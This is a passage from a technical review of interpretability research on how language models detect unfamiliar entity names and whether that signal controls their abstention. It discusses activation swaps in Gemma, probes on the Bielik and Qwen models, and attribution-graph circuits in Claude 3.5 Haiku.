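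This is the clearest negative result in the study, because the interval is narrow and the full copy shows that an edit at this location can work. But it concerns recall, not abstention. The full vector also contains much more than recognition, and can include information the model has already computed about which game "Battlefield Play4Free" is. A latent that registers only familiarity could help only indirectly, by making later heads attend more to the name, as Ferrando and colleagues proposed. That wouldn't help much if the vector for "BFP4F" held few facts for those heads to extract.

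### Swapping values between questions

To measure sufficiency and use, Che and Li paired each known-entity question, c₀, with an unknown-entity question of the same type, c₁. Let Z₀ and Z₁ be the latent's natural values on the two questions. Let Y(c, z) be 1 if the model abstains on question c when the latent has the value z, and 0 if it doesn't. The natural contrast is the difference in abstention that the latent is supposed to explain:

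Δ = mean of [Y(c₁, Z₁) − Y(c₀, Z₀)]

*Installation* copies the unknown-entity value into the known-entity question. *Removal* copies the known-entity value into the unknown-entity question, so it replaces one ordinary value with another and does not set the latent to zero. Che and Li express both effects as fractions of the natural contrast:

ρ_install = mean of [Y(c₀, Z₁) − Y(c₀, Z₀)] ÷ Δ

ρ_remove = mean of [Y(c₁, Z₁) − Y(c₁, Z₀)] ÷ Δ

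A value of 1 means that the swap reproduces or eliminates the whole difference, and 0 means that it has no net effect.

*Downstream rescue* takes two edits. The researchers first change an earlier layer in a way that reduces abstention on the unknown-entity question. They leave that edit in place and restore the signal they are testing to its original value at a later layer. If Y_U is the outcome after the earlier edit alone and Y_R the outcome after restoration, then

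ρ_rescue = mean of [Y_R − Y_U] ÷ mean of [Y(c₁, Z₁) − Y_U]

If the earlier edit works by changing this signal, restoring the signal should bring the abstentions back. Che and Li measure sufficiency with ρ_install and measure use with the larger of ρ_remove and ρ_rescue.

They had 148 pairs for Gemma. Without any edit, the model abstained on 45 of the known-entity questions and 86 of the unknown-entity ones, so the natural contrast was 41 questions, or 27.7 points. Installing the unknown-entity latent's values made the model decline 13 known-entity questions that it had answered before, but it also answered 8 that it had declined. The net change is 5, which gives

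ρ_install = (5/148) ÷ (41/148) = 5/41 ≈ 0.12

Removal lowered abstention by a net 3 questions, or 0.07 of the contrast. For the known-entity latent, the effect was 0.05 of the contrast for installation and 0.20 for removal. All four intervals include zero.

Removing the known-entity latent had the larger estimated effect, although steering with it had a much weaker effect than steering with the unknown-entity latent. The difference between 0.07 and 0.20 is only five questions, too few to rank the two latents on removal. If the ranking is real, the reason could be that the model relies more on the known-entity latent, which separates the two kinds of name more accurately.

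### Whether the tests can find an effect

Che and Li ran two positive controls to check whether their tests could have missed a real effect when they gave results near zero. One used the direction for refusing on instruction, which they fitted in the same Gemma model with pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they told the model to answer or to refuse. Setting the direction to its average value on "refuse" prompts, at one layer and one token, raised refusals by 29 points (18 to 39) on 100 new prompts. An edit with ordinary values can therefore change this model's replies. However, this edit was made at the last token of the prompt, where much less computation follows than at the entity's name.

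The other control tested grammar in Pythia-70M, a very small language model. Earlier researchers had identified 147 SAE latents that help it choose "is" after "The nurse" and "are" after "The nurses". The released test sentences reused the nouns used to find the latents, so Che and Li wrote 58 groups of new sentences. They measured the logit of the singular verb minus that of the plural verb, which averaged −3.21 after plural nouns and 4.10 after singular ones. Installing the latents' singular values after plural nouns raised this difference to 3.71, an increase of 0.95 times the natural contrast. Removal also gave 0.95, and rescue gave 0.88.

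These scores show that the tests can produce values close to 1, but the comparison favors the grammatical latents. Che and Li edited 147 of them, across all six layers, at the token directly before the verb. In Gemma, they edited one latent at one of 26 layers, several tokens before the reply.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) offers a better comparison for a single latent. It studied how four models, including Gemma 2 9B, judge statements true or false. Swapping the activations of one or two neurons between a true statement and a matching false one removed 53–57% of the models' preference for the correct verdict. A very small part of a model can therefore account for much of a decision at values it naturally takes, so the weak results for the entity latents were not inevitable.

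The result of the grammatical control also depended on how Che and Li wrote values into the model. They tried a second method, which adjusts the residual vector until the SAE's encoder outputs almost exactly the target values. With this method, installation fell from 0.95 to 0.80 and rescue from 0.88 to 0.56. Later layers use the residual vector, not the encoder's output, so an edit that brings the encoder's output closer to the target values can be less accurate for the model.

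### Familiarity beyond a single latent

Perhaps the model does use familiarity, but the two latents capture only a small part of it. To check, Che and Li fitted difference-of-averages directions at the last token of the name, at layer 15 of both Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They then swapped each question's natural value along the direction with that of its paired question.

| Signal | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
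|---|---|---|---|
| Llama direction | 0.89 (0.84 to 0.95) | 0.07 (0.02 to 0.12) | 0.26 (0.12 to 0.40) |
| Gemma direction | 0.27 (0.12 to 0.42) | 0.61 (0.46 to 0.77) | 0.09 (0.00 to 0.23) |
| Gemma unknown-entity latent | 0.12 (−0.10 to 0.34) | 0.07 (−0.12 to 0.29) | not run |
| Gemma known-entity latent | 0.05 (−0.15 to 0.24) | 0.20 (0.00 to 0.39) | not run |

Across 400 pairs of questions, the unedited Llama model declined 120 known-entity questions and 299 unknown-entity ones. Copying the latent's value at the end of the name from each unknown-entity question into its partner raised the 120 to 280, so an ordinary "unfamiliar" value there is almost enough to produce this model's usual rate of abstention on unknown entities. The reverse swap lowered the 299 only to 287. Gemma showed the opposite pattern. Copying values from known-entity questions into unknown-entity ones lowered abstentions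 from 86 to 61, while the reverse raised them only from 45 to 56.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains how such asymmetries can arise. Suppose a model declines if *either* of two signals is on. Switching one on makes it decline, but switching one off has no effect while the other stays on. If the model declines only when *both* are on, switching either off makes it answer, but switching only one on has no effect. Llama's installation and removal scores look like the "either" case. For example, either an unfamiliar name or a failure to find the fact might trigger abstention. Gemma looks more like the "both" case.

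The rescue results fit this explanation for Gemma but less well for Llama. In Gemma, an edit at layer 8 reduced abstentions from 86 to 64, and restoring the direction at layer 15 brought back only 2 of the 22 lost abstentions. This would be expected if abstention needs several signals and the earlier edit disturbed more than one. In Llama, the earlier edit removed 50 abstentions and restoration brought back 13. If either signal were enough on its own, restoring one should have brought back most of the 50.

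Both patterns are also harder to interpret because abstention is a yes-or-no outcome that depends on underlying scores. If many known-entity questions score just below the threshold at which Llama declines, and most unknown-entity questions score far above it, equal shifts in the two directions will change very different numbers of replies. Llama could then show a large installation effect and a small removal effect without any second signal.

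Even so, the dense directions are good evidence that something about the name affects abstention at natural values in both models. They don't prove that familiarity is responsible. Che and Li matched their pairs only by question type, so the directions may partly encode name length or token rarity.

### Natural values in unnatural combinations

Setting one direction to a value it naturally takes can still produce an unnatural residual vector. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple geometric proof. Suppose a model's states all lie within a circle of radius 1, so (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both allowed. Replacing the second coordinate of (1, 0) with that of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and therefore outside the circle, although each coordinate is ordinary.

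This applies to Che and Li's swaps. For the unknown-entity latent, changing the reading by one unit requires moving about 3.5 units along the decoder direction, and nothing ensures that any real question combines that much of the direction with the rest of the vector. Che and Li acknowledge the problem. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves more generally that, under its assumptions, a steered vector has zero probability of exactly matching the vector for any real prompt. But exact matching is a very strict standard, and because the proof covers tiny edits as well as huge ones, it can't be used to identify which edits are misleading.

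Grant and colleagues distinguish harmless departures, which later layers do not respond to, from "pernicious" ones, which activate pathways the model never normally uses. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested how often the pernicious kind occurs by building hidden pathways into four models. The pathways were inactive on every ordinary test prompt. When the researchers searched for edits that would change a pronoun, 81–100% of the successful edits worked mainly through the hidden pathways, provided that those pathways involved individual units leaving their normal range.

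The problem was much rarer in unmodified models. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, at most 0.8% of the successful edits depended on units outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, however, about 30% did on one task, with a search method that Liu and Chen had deliberately prevented from using the genuine signal. Their check can also miss pathways where each unit stays within its normal range but the combination is unusual.

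This is moderately reassuring about Che and Li's swaps, but less so about the published steering. Liu and Chen pushed along a difference of averages by up to 5 times the natural difference, while the published steering raises the unknown-entity latent by about 25 times the average gap between known and unknown entities. Much gentler edits have worked in other research. Those in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), a study of Gemma 3, kept the vectors within the ordinary variation between prompts.

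### How the tests could understate the latents' role

One argument in the latents' favor is that later layers may compensate for a change, which is known as *self-repair*. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) replaced the output of single attention layers in a 7-billion-parameter model with outputs from other prompts. For middle layers, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the resulting drop in the score of the model's preferred word. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found the same effect for individual attention heads in several families of models. For example, if a head directly adds 0.5 to the right word's logit, but replacing its output lowers that logit by only 0.2, later components have made up the other 0.3. The amount of self-repair varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the original loss.

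If later layers also offset 70% of the effect of removing the unknown-entity latent, the measured 0.07 would correspond to an original contribution of about 0.24. This estimate is rough because the 70% figure comes from whole attention layers and a different task. With a contribution of that size, the latent would play a real part in abstention, but other signals would still account for most of the contrast.

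Ahmad and colleagues have a newer account of self-repair that bears on the asymmetries. They argue that the compensating components do not switch on in response to damage. They already oppose the signal in the intact model, and the opposition eases when the signal weakens. Within the natural range, a component's contribution to the verdict follows a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

Here λ is 1 when the signal has its normal value and −1 when it has the value from the opposite statement, and "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the signal. A negative γ marks a *counterweight*. Of the 81 components tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights.

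Self-repair of this kind would dampen natural-value swaps as well as deletions, so Che and Li's tests have the same problem. But linear self-repair dampens changes equally in both directions. If it were strong enough to hide most of Llama's removal effect, it should also have shrunk the installation effect, which reached 0.89. Linear self-repair therefore can't explain the Llama asymmetry by itself.

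The signal may also be spread over many latents. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of Claude 3 Sonnet that Anthropic first published in 2024, mentions that interesting steering effects usually required values outside a feature's observed range. The researchers suspected this was because they changed one feature at a time, when several related ones would normally be active together. On this view, an extreme change to one latent has a similar effect to ordinary changes in many. Gemma's dense direction gives the idea some support, since removing its natural value cut abstention by 16.9 points, compared with 2.0 for the unknown-entity latent alone. If the idea is right, familiarity could still cause abstention, but the single latent would not be the whole mechanism.

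Information may also be spread over tokens and layers. An edit at one token can then badly understate how much the model uses a signal, as it did for the refusal direction. Ferrando and colleagues' weight ablation, which covered every layer and token, is still the best evidence that the model uses the unknown-entity direction, and Che and Li did not repeat it. They also did not run rescue on either latent, so they treat their removal scores as lower bounds on use.

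With only 148 pairs, the experiment cannot measure small effects precisely. The upper end of the interval is 0.34 for installing the unknown-entity latent and 0.39 for removing the known-entity latent. The experiment makes it very unlikely that either latent's value at the end of a name accounts for most of Gemma's abstention contrast, but a contribution of a quarter or a third remains possible.

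## Recognising a name without controlling the answer

Che and Li found that the two Gemma latents explain little of the model's abstention at their ordinary values. This result might not hold elsewhere, because it concerns individual latents in Gemma 2 2B, a small model from 2024. In 2026, other researchers looked for the known/unknown signal in newer models and with other methods. They found it easily, and often more clearly than Ferrando and colleagues had, but they had much less success using it to make a model decline the right questions.

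### Fewer refusals, more wrong answers

In *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, Vicentino repeated the search for entity latents in Qwen3.6-27B. This is an open model tuned for reasoning, about ten times the size of Gemma 2 2B. The search used a Top-K SAE, which keeps a fixed number of the most active latents at each token and sets the rest to zero. As in Gemma, the signal was strongest in the middle layers.

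The best latent, at layer 31, separated known from unknown entities with an AUROC of 0.814 (95% interval 0.731 to 0.898). A linear probe, a classifier that learns one weight for each number in the residual vector, reached 0.887 (0.823 to 0.941) at layer 32. A plain difference of averages reached 0.859. Vicentino treats the latent and the probe as statistically indistinguishable and concludes that the SAE makes the signal easier to interpret but no easier to detect. However, the intervals are wide, as expected with about 50 names of each kind, so the probe could well be better.

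Vicentino then tested whether the signal could make the model decline more selectively, which the paper calls *refusal calibration*. Steering with the single best latent had no effect, but ablating 200 latents together (0.3% of the dictionary) had a large effect. As a control, Vicentino ablated random sets of 200 latents, and the chosen set's effect was 4 to 8 standard deviations from the random sets' effects.

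Vicentino then had Claude judge whether the replies were correct. On known entities, the ablation had raised the share of wrong answers from 62% to 77% and lowered the share of correct ones from 8% to 0%. The remaining replies, presumably refusals and evasions, fell from 30% to 23%. Counting only refusals would make this look like a success, because a better-calibrated model should refuse less often on names it knows.

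The random control could not have revealed this, because it only tests whether the chosen latents matter more than others, not whether their effect is desirable. It may also be an easy test to pass. In a Top-K SAE, most latents are zero at any given token, so ablating a random set often removes very little. The chosen latents were presumably active much more often, and removing any 200 active latents might damage the model's answers. Such general damage could produce the same figures, although Vicentino describes the 200 latents as a circuit that induces hallucination.

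Qwen's accuracy was also oddly low before any edit, at 8% on questions about "known" entities. The questions may have been hard or the judge strict, but a model can also recognise many names without having learned much about the entities.

### Detecting and declining along different directions

A latent that accurately detects a concept can still be poor for steering, because detecting a concept and producing it in text are different functions. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) gives each latent in Gemma 2 models an input score for how well its activity matches the concept in the text, and an output score for how well steering with it produces related words. Latents with high output scores steered much better, while those with high input scores were relatively ineffective, even when they seemed relevant. Researchers who choose latents because they fire on unfamiliar names are selecting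 them by how they respond to input.

In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the separation between recognising a name and controlling the answer as an angle. They gave the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 50 questions about invented things, such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?", and 50 about real ones. From layer 5 onward, a linear probe separated the two sets perfectly. A difference-of-averages direction did too, but steering with it made the model decline to answer less often. They also found an SAE latent that fired on 88% of the invented entities and none of the real ones. Amplifying it as much as 50-fold did not change how often the model declined.

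Many of the invented names look invented, which makes perfect detection less impressive. The length of the name's input vector, before any layer has processed it, was alone enough to sort the questions with 83% accuracy. Galeone and colleagues reply that the model also distinguishes obscure real entities from common ones, with an AUROC of 0.993 for a single attention head. This makes it less likely that the signal is purely superficial.

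Galeone and colleagues built two further directions from the model's output vocabulary to compare detecting an unknown entity with declining to answer. Each token has a vector, and the token's score rises when the residual stream points along that vector. For the detection direction, they averaged the vectors of five cautious openers ("I", "Unfortunately", "There", "It", "This") and subtracted the average for five confident ones ("The", "In", "Paris", "Tokyo", "1"). For the declining direction, they used "No", "cannot", "doesn't" and "I" minus "The", "Yes", "is" and "It". The cosine of the angle between the two directions was 0.12 (about 83 degrees). It stayed between 0.12 and 0.20 across four models and was almost identical before and after Gemma's fine-tuning. They take this as a sign that detecting an unknown entity and acting on that detection are separate computations.

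The word lists alone could produce most of this number. "I" is on the positive side of both lists and "The" on the negative side of both, while "It" is on opposite sides. Suppose that the vectors of different tokens were all the same length and at right angles to one another. The two directions would then have squared lengths of 0.4 and 0.5, and their dot product would be 1/20 + 1/20 − 1/20 = 0.05, so

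cosine = 0.05 ÷ √(0.4 × 0.5) ≈ 0.11

The researchers used the same lists for every model, so similar cosine values across models are unsurprising. The cosine is therefore weak evidence of how a model represents its own lack of knowledge.

Their difference-of-averages direction doesn't depend on word lists, and its cosine with the declining direction was −0.06. But Galeone and colleagues accept that the angle between directions can't predict whether a behaviour is steerable. They could completely control whether Gemma put code-formatting marks around its JSON output, even though a direction fitted to activations was again almost at right angles to the one that worked.

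Their steering results are more informative and show some control over the answers. Steering along the detection direction built from word lists, at layers 20 to 25 of 26, reduced made-up answers to questions about invented entities from about 70% to 40%, while the model still answered all 50 real questions. This direction promotes cautious opening words just before the model replies, so it may work by changing how the reply begins, without involving entity recognition.

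Galeone and colleagues then rotated this direction 15 degrees toward the declining one and tested it on 115 new questions. Refusals rose from 40% to 73% for obviously invented names and from 13% to 60% for plausible ones, such as the "Treaty of Valmora". The model wrongly refused only one of 55 questions about real names. This selectivity is good, but the rotation may have contributed nothing to it. They did not try the unrotated direction on these questions, and in an earlier test with 20 invented entities, the model refused 80% to 90% of the time at every angle from 0 to 90 degrees.

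Galeone and colleagues' direction backfired, but Che and Li, who also subtracted averages in the same model, obtained a direction that changed abstention as expected at natural values. Che and Li read their direction at the last token of the name, while Galeone and colleagues read theirs at the end of the prompt. Galeone and colleagues suspect that their direction captured differences in how the questions were built, which a high AUROC would not reveal.

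### Famous, obscure and invented names

Steering experiments can fail because the edit was poor. Another approach is to leave the model unedited and check whether it declines to answer when its familiarity signal is strong. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, did this with four models from the Polish Bielik family, with 1.5, 4.5, 7 and 11 billion parameters. The test used names of athletes, cities, writers and musicians, and each domain had 42 famous names, 42 real but obscure names and 42 invented names that sounded Polish. The prompt asked who the person was, or what the city was, and requested a one-sentence answer.

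Brzezinka measured *activation dispersion*, which is how widely activity spreads across the neurons of a feed-forward block. The idea was that recalling a known entity might use a compact set of neurons, while making something up might involve many. If aᵢ is the activation of neuron i, its share of the total is

pᵢ = aᵢ² ÷ Σⱼ aⱼ²

and two statistics summarise the shares:

IPR = Σᵢ pᵢ²

S = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

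The inverse participation ratio (IPR) is high when a few neurons dominate, and the entropy S is high when activity is spread out. If four neurons each have an activation of 1, each has a 0.25 share of the total squared activation, and the IPR is 0.25. If the first neuron's activation is 3, its share is 0.75 and the IPR rises to 0.58. 1/IPR, which can be read as the effective number of active neurons, drops from 4 to 1.7. Neither statistic needs training or labels, and both come from a single pass through the prompt, before the model writes anything.

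The table gives the results for athletes. The AUROC columns compare famous names with invented ones. The last two columns show how many of the 42 famous athletes had all five sampled answers judged correct. The strict judge failed any answer with a factual error and sometimes failed answers that were only cut short. The lenient judge accepted omissions and cut-off sentences.

| Model | Dispersion AUROC | Linear probe AUROC | All correct, strict | All correct, lenient |
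|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.946 | 0.991 | 0 | 6 |
| 4.5B | 0.984 | 1.000 | 2 | 16 |
| 7B | 0.957 | 0.990 | 10 | 24 |
| 11B | 0.972 | 0.997 | 19 | 33 |

Familiarity is already close to its ceiling in the smallest model, while the number of reliable answers rises steeply with size. The AUROCs are the best from dozens of layers, which inflates them. When Brzezinka shuffled the labels and repeated the search, the best layer still reached about 0.70 or higher in 5% of shuffles, so 0.70 is a fairer baseline than 0.5. Choosing the layer on half the names and testing it on the other half gave AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.97 for dispersion, so the choice of layer explains little of the result.

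Name length is a more serious concern. In the two smaller models, famous athletes' names averaged 3.2 tokens and invented ones 3.9. Token count alone separated them with an AUROC of 0.681, or 0.612 in the larger models, which split names into tokens differently. Brzezinka's main control compares famous athletes with obscure real ones, and dispersion separates these at 0.97 to 1.00. This rules out the oddness of invented names as the explanation, but not length, because token count still separates the two groups at 0.694 in the smaller models. The writers and musicians provide a better control, because token count separated their famous and invented names no better than chance, while dispersion still reached 0.95 to 0.98.

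However, dispersion doesn't reflect only familiarity. It also separated obscure athletes from invented ones, at 0.70 to 0.82, although the models knew almost nothing about either group. It may respond to unusual spelling, or the models may have seen some of the obscure names a few times.

Dispersion poorly and inconsistently separated the famous athletes a model describes correctly from those it gets wrong, though it should separate them if it measures reliability. In the 11B model, dispersion scored only 0.681. A linear probe scored 0.929, but only nine athletes were in the "wrong" group. In the 1.5B model, where the groups were most evenly balanced, the probe scored just 0.584. A larger model may therefore carry a separate signal of whether its answer will be right, but this sample is too small to establish one.

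Brzezinka also measured how much the five sampled answers disagreed in meaning, and this predicted errors at 0.78 to 0.87. This isn't a fair comparison with the much lower result for dispersion, because the disagreement score was tested on all 126 athletes, including the invented ones. A signal that detected only familiarity would also do well on that set.

The Bielik models' familiarity signal almost never led them to abstain or hedge. Of their 2,520 answers about athletes, two were refusals and one was hedged, although two-thirds of the answers were about obscure or invented athletes. The request for a one-sentence answer probably discouraged abstention, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Google's Gemma-4-12B often declined under the same prompts. It declined in all five samples for 24 of the 42 invented athletes, 28 of the obscure ones and 7 of the famous ones. Some of those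 refusals about famous athletes may have been justified, since the model described only 7 famous athletes correctly every time.

Gemma-4-12B abstained often and selectively, while the smaller Gemma-4-E4B almost never abstained and did not consistently decline for any athlete. Yet a linear probe separated famous from obscure names equally well in both models, with an average AUROC of 0.94 across the four domains. Something else must therefore determine whether the signal the probe reads affects the reply, and fine-tuning is the obvious candidate. Brzezinka did not edit the signal, so it may still be part of what makes Gemma-4-12B decline.

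### Recognising a name and knowing a fact

The small Bielik models' typical error was to identify a famous athlete correctly and then add achievements that never happened. For example, they credited the footballer Robert Lewandowski with a world championship he never won. A familiarity signal does not flag such an error, because the model recognises Lewandowski and is wrong about only one fact about him.

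Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, explains why knowledge of this kind has to be stored fact by fact. If a university was founded in the past 500 years or so, identifying the exact year takes log₂ 500, or about 9 bits. General knowledge about universities barely reduces this, and remembering the university's name clearly doesn't reduce it either. Li estimates from earlier research that models store roughly 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, so a small model can't store most such details.

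Training text makes the difference larger. Every passage about a university contains its name, but only some give the founding year, so a model has many more chances to learn the name. But text mentions countries and their capitals together so often that a model usually knows the capital of any country it recognises. Capitals are therefore a poor test of whether a signal tracks the name or the fact. Many of Galeone and colleagues' questions were about capitals, and the unedited Gemma answered all 45 of their easy and obscure real questions correctly.

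Li gives an example of the gap between recognising a name and recalling facts about it closing over time. In May 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o recognised Hackergame, an annual Chinese hacking contest, but invented names for its challenges. Nine months later, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed 19 real challenge titles from the 2023 contest. Li also found that accuracy on obscure facts rises with the logarithm of model size across 93 open models. This fits the Bielik results, where correct answers increased with size while recognition barely changed.

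The gap also affects how researchers should label entities. Li and Shi (2026), in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, measured how well 36 models recognise 4,685 entities, including people and tools. They asked an open question about each one, because a question about a single fact would wrongly count an entity as unknown if the model knew only other facts about it. They counted an entity as recognised if the reply contained at least one specific, correct fact that the model couldn't have guessed. This is a sensible test of recognition, but passing it is weak evidence that the model can answer another question about the entity. Li and Shi also found that a model's report of whether it knows an entity reflects how prominent the entity is in training text more than what the model can recall.

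Steering a model towards "known" can't supply a fact it never learned, such as a person's birthplace, so it can't be expected to correct a wrong answer about that fact. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) describes steering seven models, with 117 million to 7 billion parameters, along directions that probes used to detect hallucination. Across 42 combinations of model and steering strength, no hallucinated answer became correct. The paper suggests that the directions may accompany hallucination without causing it, or that the edits were badly tuned. Missing facts could also explain the result. Measuring whether the models declined to answer more often would have been a better test of control, although six of the seven were base models, which aren't trained to decline.

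### Holding the name fixed

On the familiarity reading, the signal tracks only the name, so it should not depend on whether the model knows the fact being asked about. Researchers could test this by asking different questions about the same name. A higher signal for the facts the model knew would count against this reading.

A change in a signal isn't enough on its own, because signals also respond to wording. Brzezinka trained a probe on questions about cities that began "What is" and tested it on questions about athletes that began "Who is". In the 7B model, its AUROC was only 0.637. Wording caused at least some of these losses, since a probe trained on writers worked almost perfectly on cities once both sets used the same question. Questions about an institution's founding year are also almost always harder than questions about its country, so a signal could respond to the type of question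 without carrying any information about the individual fact.

A crossed design would remove both problems. Suppose that a model knows the first athlete's birthplace but not her birth year, and the second athlete's birth year but not her birthplace. Let s be the value of the signal, and compute

D = [s(first, place) − s(first, year)] − [s(second, place) − s(second, year)]

If s is only a familiarity term for the name plus a term for the type of question, both terms cancel and D is zero. If s also rises by one unit whenever the model knows the fact, D is 2. An average D reliably above zero across many such pairs would show that the signal contains information about individual facts.

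It also matters where researchers read the signal. These models process text from left to right, so the vector at a name can't reflect later words. In "12 Angry Men was directed by", the signal at "Men" is the same whatever words follow. The test therefore works only if the question comes before the name or if researchers read the signal at the end of the prompt.

None of the evidence so far meets these conditions. Brzezinka asked one question per name. Ferrando and colleagues came closer when they used a latent to predict errors, because they read it after the whole question and used only questions the model had answered. But they compared right and wrong answers across different names, so the wrong answers could have involved less familiar names.

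Even a clearly positive D would show only that the signal tracks knowledge of the fact. To test whether it also controls the decision to answer, researchers could take two questions about the same athlete, one the model answers correctly and one it declines, and swap the signal's values between them. Familiarity with the athlete would be the same in both, so it could not be the reason if the model then declined the question it had answered before.

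## The default "can't answer" circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In the small open models, a clear familiarity signal often had little influence on whether the model answered. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic researchers Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) describe a circuit that seems to connect the two in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model released in October 2024. On their account, the model leans toward declining every question, and recognising a name or topic switches this tendency off. The model can then hallucinate when a name is familiar enough to switch the tendency off but the model lacks the fact. They tested this account with ten edits across four questions.

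### Tracing a reply backwards

Lindsey and colleagues found the circuit with *attribution graphs*, which map the steps that led a model to one particular word on one particular prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, explain how to build them. They first train a *cross-layer transcoder*, which resembles an SAE but imitates the output of the model's feed-forward blocks instead of reconstructing the vector it reads. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the block outputs at that layer and all later ones. If aₖ lists the feature activations at layer k, the imitation of the block at layer n is

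ŷₙ = D₁,ₙa₁ + D₂,ₙa₂ + … + Dₙ,ₙaₙ

where the matrix Dₖ,ₙ holds what the features of layer k write at layer n. The transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features.

The researchers then put the transcoder in place of the feed-forward blocks. For the prompt they are studying, they add back whatever the transcoder got wrong and freeze the attention patterns at their original values. Features now affect one another by simple addition. Before its threshold, the reading of feature t is

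hₜ = Σₛ aₛwₛ,ₜ

where aₛ is the activation of an earlier feature s and wₛ,ₜ is the strength of its connection to t. (The sum also includes contributions from the prompt's tokens and from the error terms.) Each product is an arrow in the graph, and a negative one means that s inhibits t.

Suppose a "can't answer" feature gets 6 units from features that detect a chat with an assistant and 3 from features for unfamiliar names. Its reading is 9, so it is active. If the name is familiar, the 3 units disappear and other features might contribute −6, which brings the reading to 0 and turns the feature off.

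A graph of this kind describes a stand-in for the model, so it provides only hypotheses, and researchers have to check them by editing the model itself. Because the method freezes attention, the graph shows what information moved from the name to the end of the prompt, but not why the attention heads attended to the name. It would therefore miss the mechanism that Ferrando and colleagues proposed for Gemma, in which an unfamiliar name receives less attention. The published graphs are also a selection from a larger set, and Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

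### Two athletes named Michael

The main example uses an invented person, Michael Batkin. When the researchers gave Haiku the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" outside the chat format, it continued with "pickleball". When they asked in a chat which sport he plays and requested a one-word answer, it responded with an apology and a statement that it could find no definitive record of him. Lindsey and colleagues attribute this difference between formats to fine-tuning.

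They built a graph for the first word of the apology. Sports features pushed the model toward naming a sport, but a stronger push came from a group of "can't answer" features. On other text, these features are active when the assistant questions a user's premise or lacks the information to reply. They had two main inputs:

- features that are active in almost any chat between a human and an assistant;
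- "unknown name" features, which the name's tokens and a general feature for first names activate.

Abstention is called the default because the chat format directly provides a constant push toward declining, which other features must overcome. The term does not imply that Haiku declines most questions. The "unknown name" label is less certain than it sounds. On ordinary text, these features simply fire on last names, and the researchers chose the label based on the features' role in the circuit.

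For the same question about Michael Jordan, Haiku answered "Basketball". The "can't answer" features were weak or inactive. In the graph, a group of "known answer" and "known entity" features inhibited them. This group is active when someone asks the assistant about things it probably knows. Features for Jordan himself also inhibited the "can't answer" features and activated the known-answer group.

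To test the circuit, the researchers set whole groups of features to multiples of a reference activation. The table lists the strengths and the most likely openings of the model's reply.

| Question about | Group edited | Strength | Most likely opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batkin | none | | "I" (start of an apology), 99.7% |
| Batkin | can't answer | −10× | "Chess", 39% |
| Batkin | known answer | +5× | "Chess", 51%; apology, 9% |
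| Batkin | unknown name | −20× | "Chess", 88%; apology, 1% |
| Jordan | none | | "Basketball", 99.9% |
| Jordan | can't answer | +20× | apology, 54%; "Basketball", 34% |
| Jordan | known answer | −20× | "Hypothetical", "Playoffs" or "Underspecified", 91% |
| Jordan | unknown name | +20× | "Basketball", 99% |

All three edits to the Batkin question had the effects expected from the circuit. On the Jordan question, strengthening the "can't answer" group made an apology the most likely opening, but suppressing the known-answer group produced strange one-word replies instead of an ordinary abstention. "Underspecified" could express doubt, but "Playoffs" looks more like a damaged attempt to answer.

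Strengthening the unknown-name group had almost no effect on the Jordan question, and Lindsey and colleagues note that the model broke down before it abstained. Steering the known-answer features had more effect in Haiku, whereas steering the unknown-entity latent had more effect in Gemma 2. This may be because the Gemma latent affects the decision to decline more directly than Haiku's unknown-name features do, since Ferrando and colleagues also steered at the tokens just before the reply. If so, latents with similar labels in the two models could have different functions.

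### How strong the edits were

The steering strengths matter for the same reason as in Gemma. A transcoder feature's activation can't fall below zero, so none of the negative values in the table occur naturally. To test the Batkin circuit, the researchers set the "can't answer" group to −10×. A gentler test would be to lower the group to its level on the Jordan question, which was at most 10% of its level on the Batkin question.

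The positive strengths also appear to be far outside the natural range. In a later test, the researchers multiplied known-answer features that were inactive on the prompt, so that multiplier must be relative to activations on another prompt, presumably Jordan's. If the table uses the same kind of scale, +20× means about 20 times the level at which the "can't answer" features accompanied a near-certain apology for Batkin. For Jordan, this strength produced an apology only 54% of the time, so information about Jordan must strongly promote "basketball" by other routes.

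Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that they needed "quite high" strengths to get interesting effects, and conclude that they had found only part of the mechanism. That conclusion seems right. The edits show that these groups of features can control the reply, mostly in the direction the graph predicts. They don't show how much of Haiku's abstention the groups explain at their ordinary values, which is what Che and Li measured for the Gemma latents. Copying the known-answer activations from the Jordan question into the Batkin question at 1× would have been a much better test.

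Raising the known-answer group for Batkin reduced the other two groups to 13% and 32% of their reference levels. Such changes inside the model are weaker evidence than they look, because the editing method holds features in earlier layers at the values the graph implies, which makes some agreement with the graph automatic. Lindsey and colleagues therefore put more weight on changes in the model's replies.

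### Andrej Karpathy's papers

The researchers asked Haiku to name one paper by Josh Batson, a co-author of the study. Haiku declined, and none of the known-answer features were active. The researchers then raised those features to two strengths. At one of these, +15×, Haiku called Batson an American author and credited him with a made-up work, "The Batson Principle".

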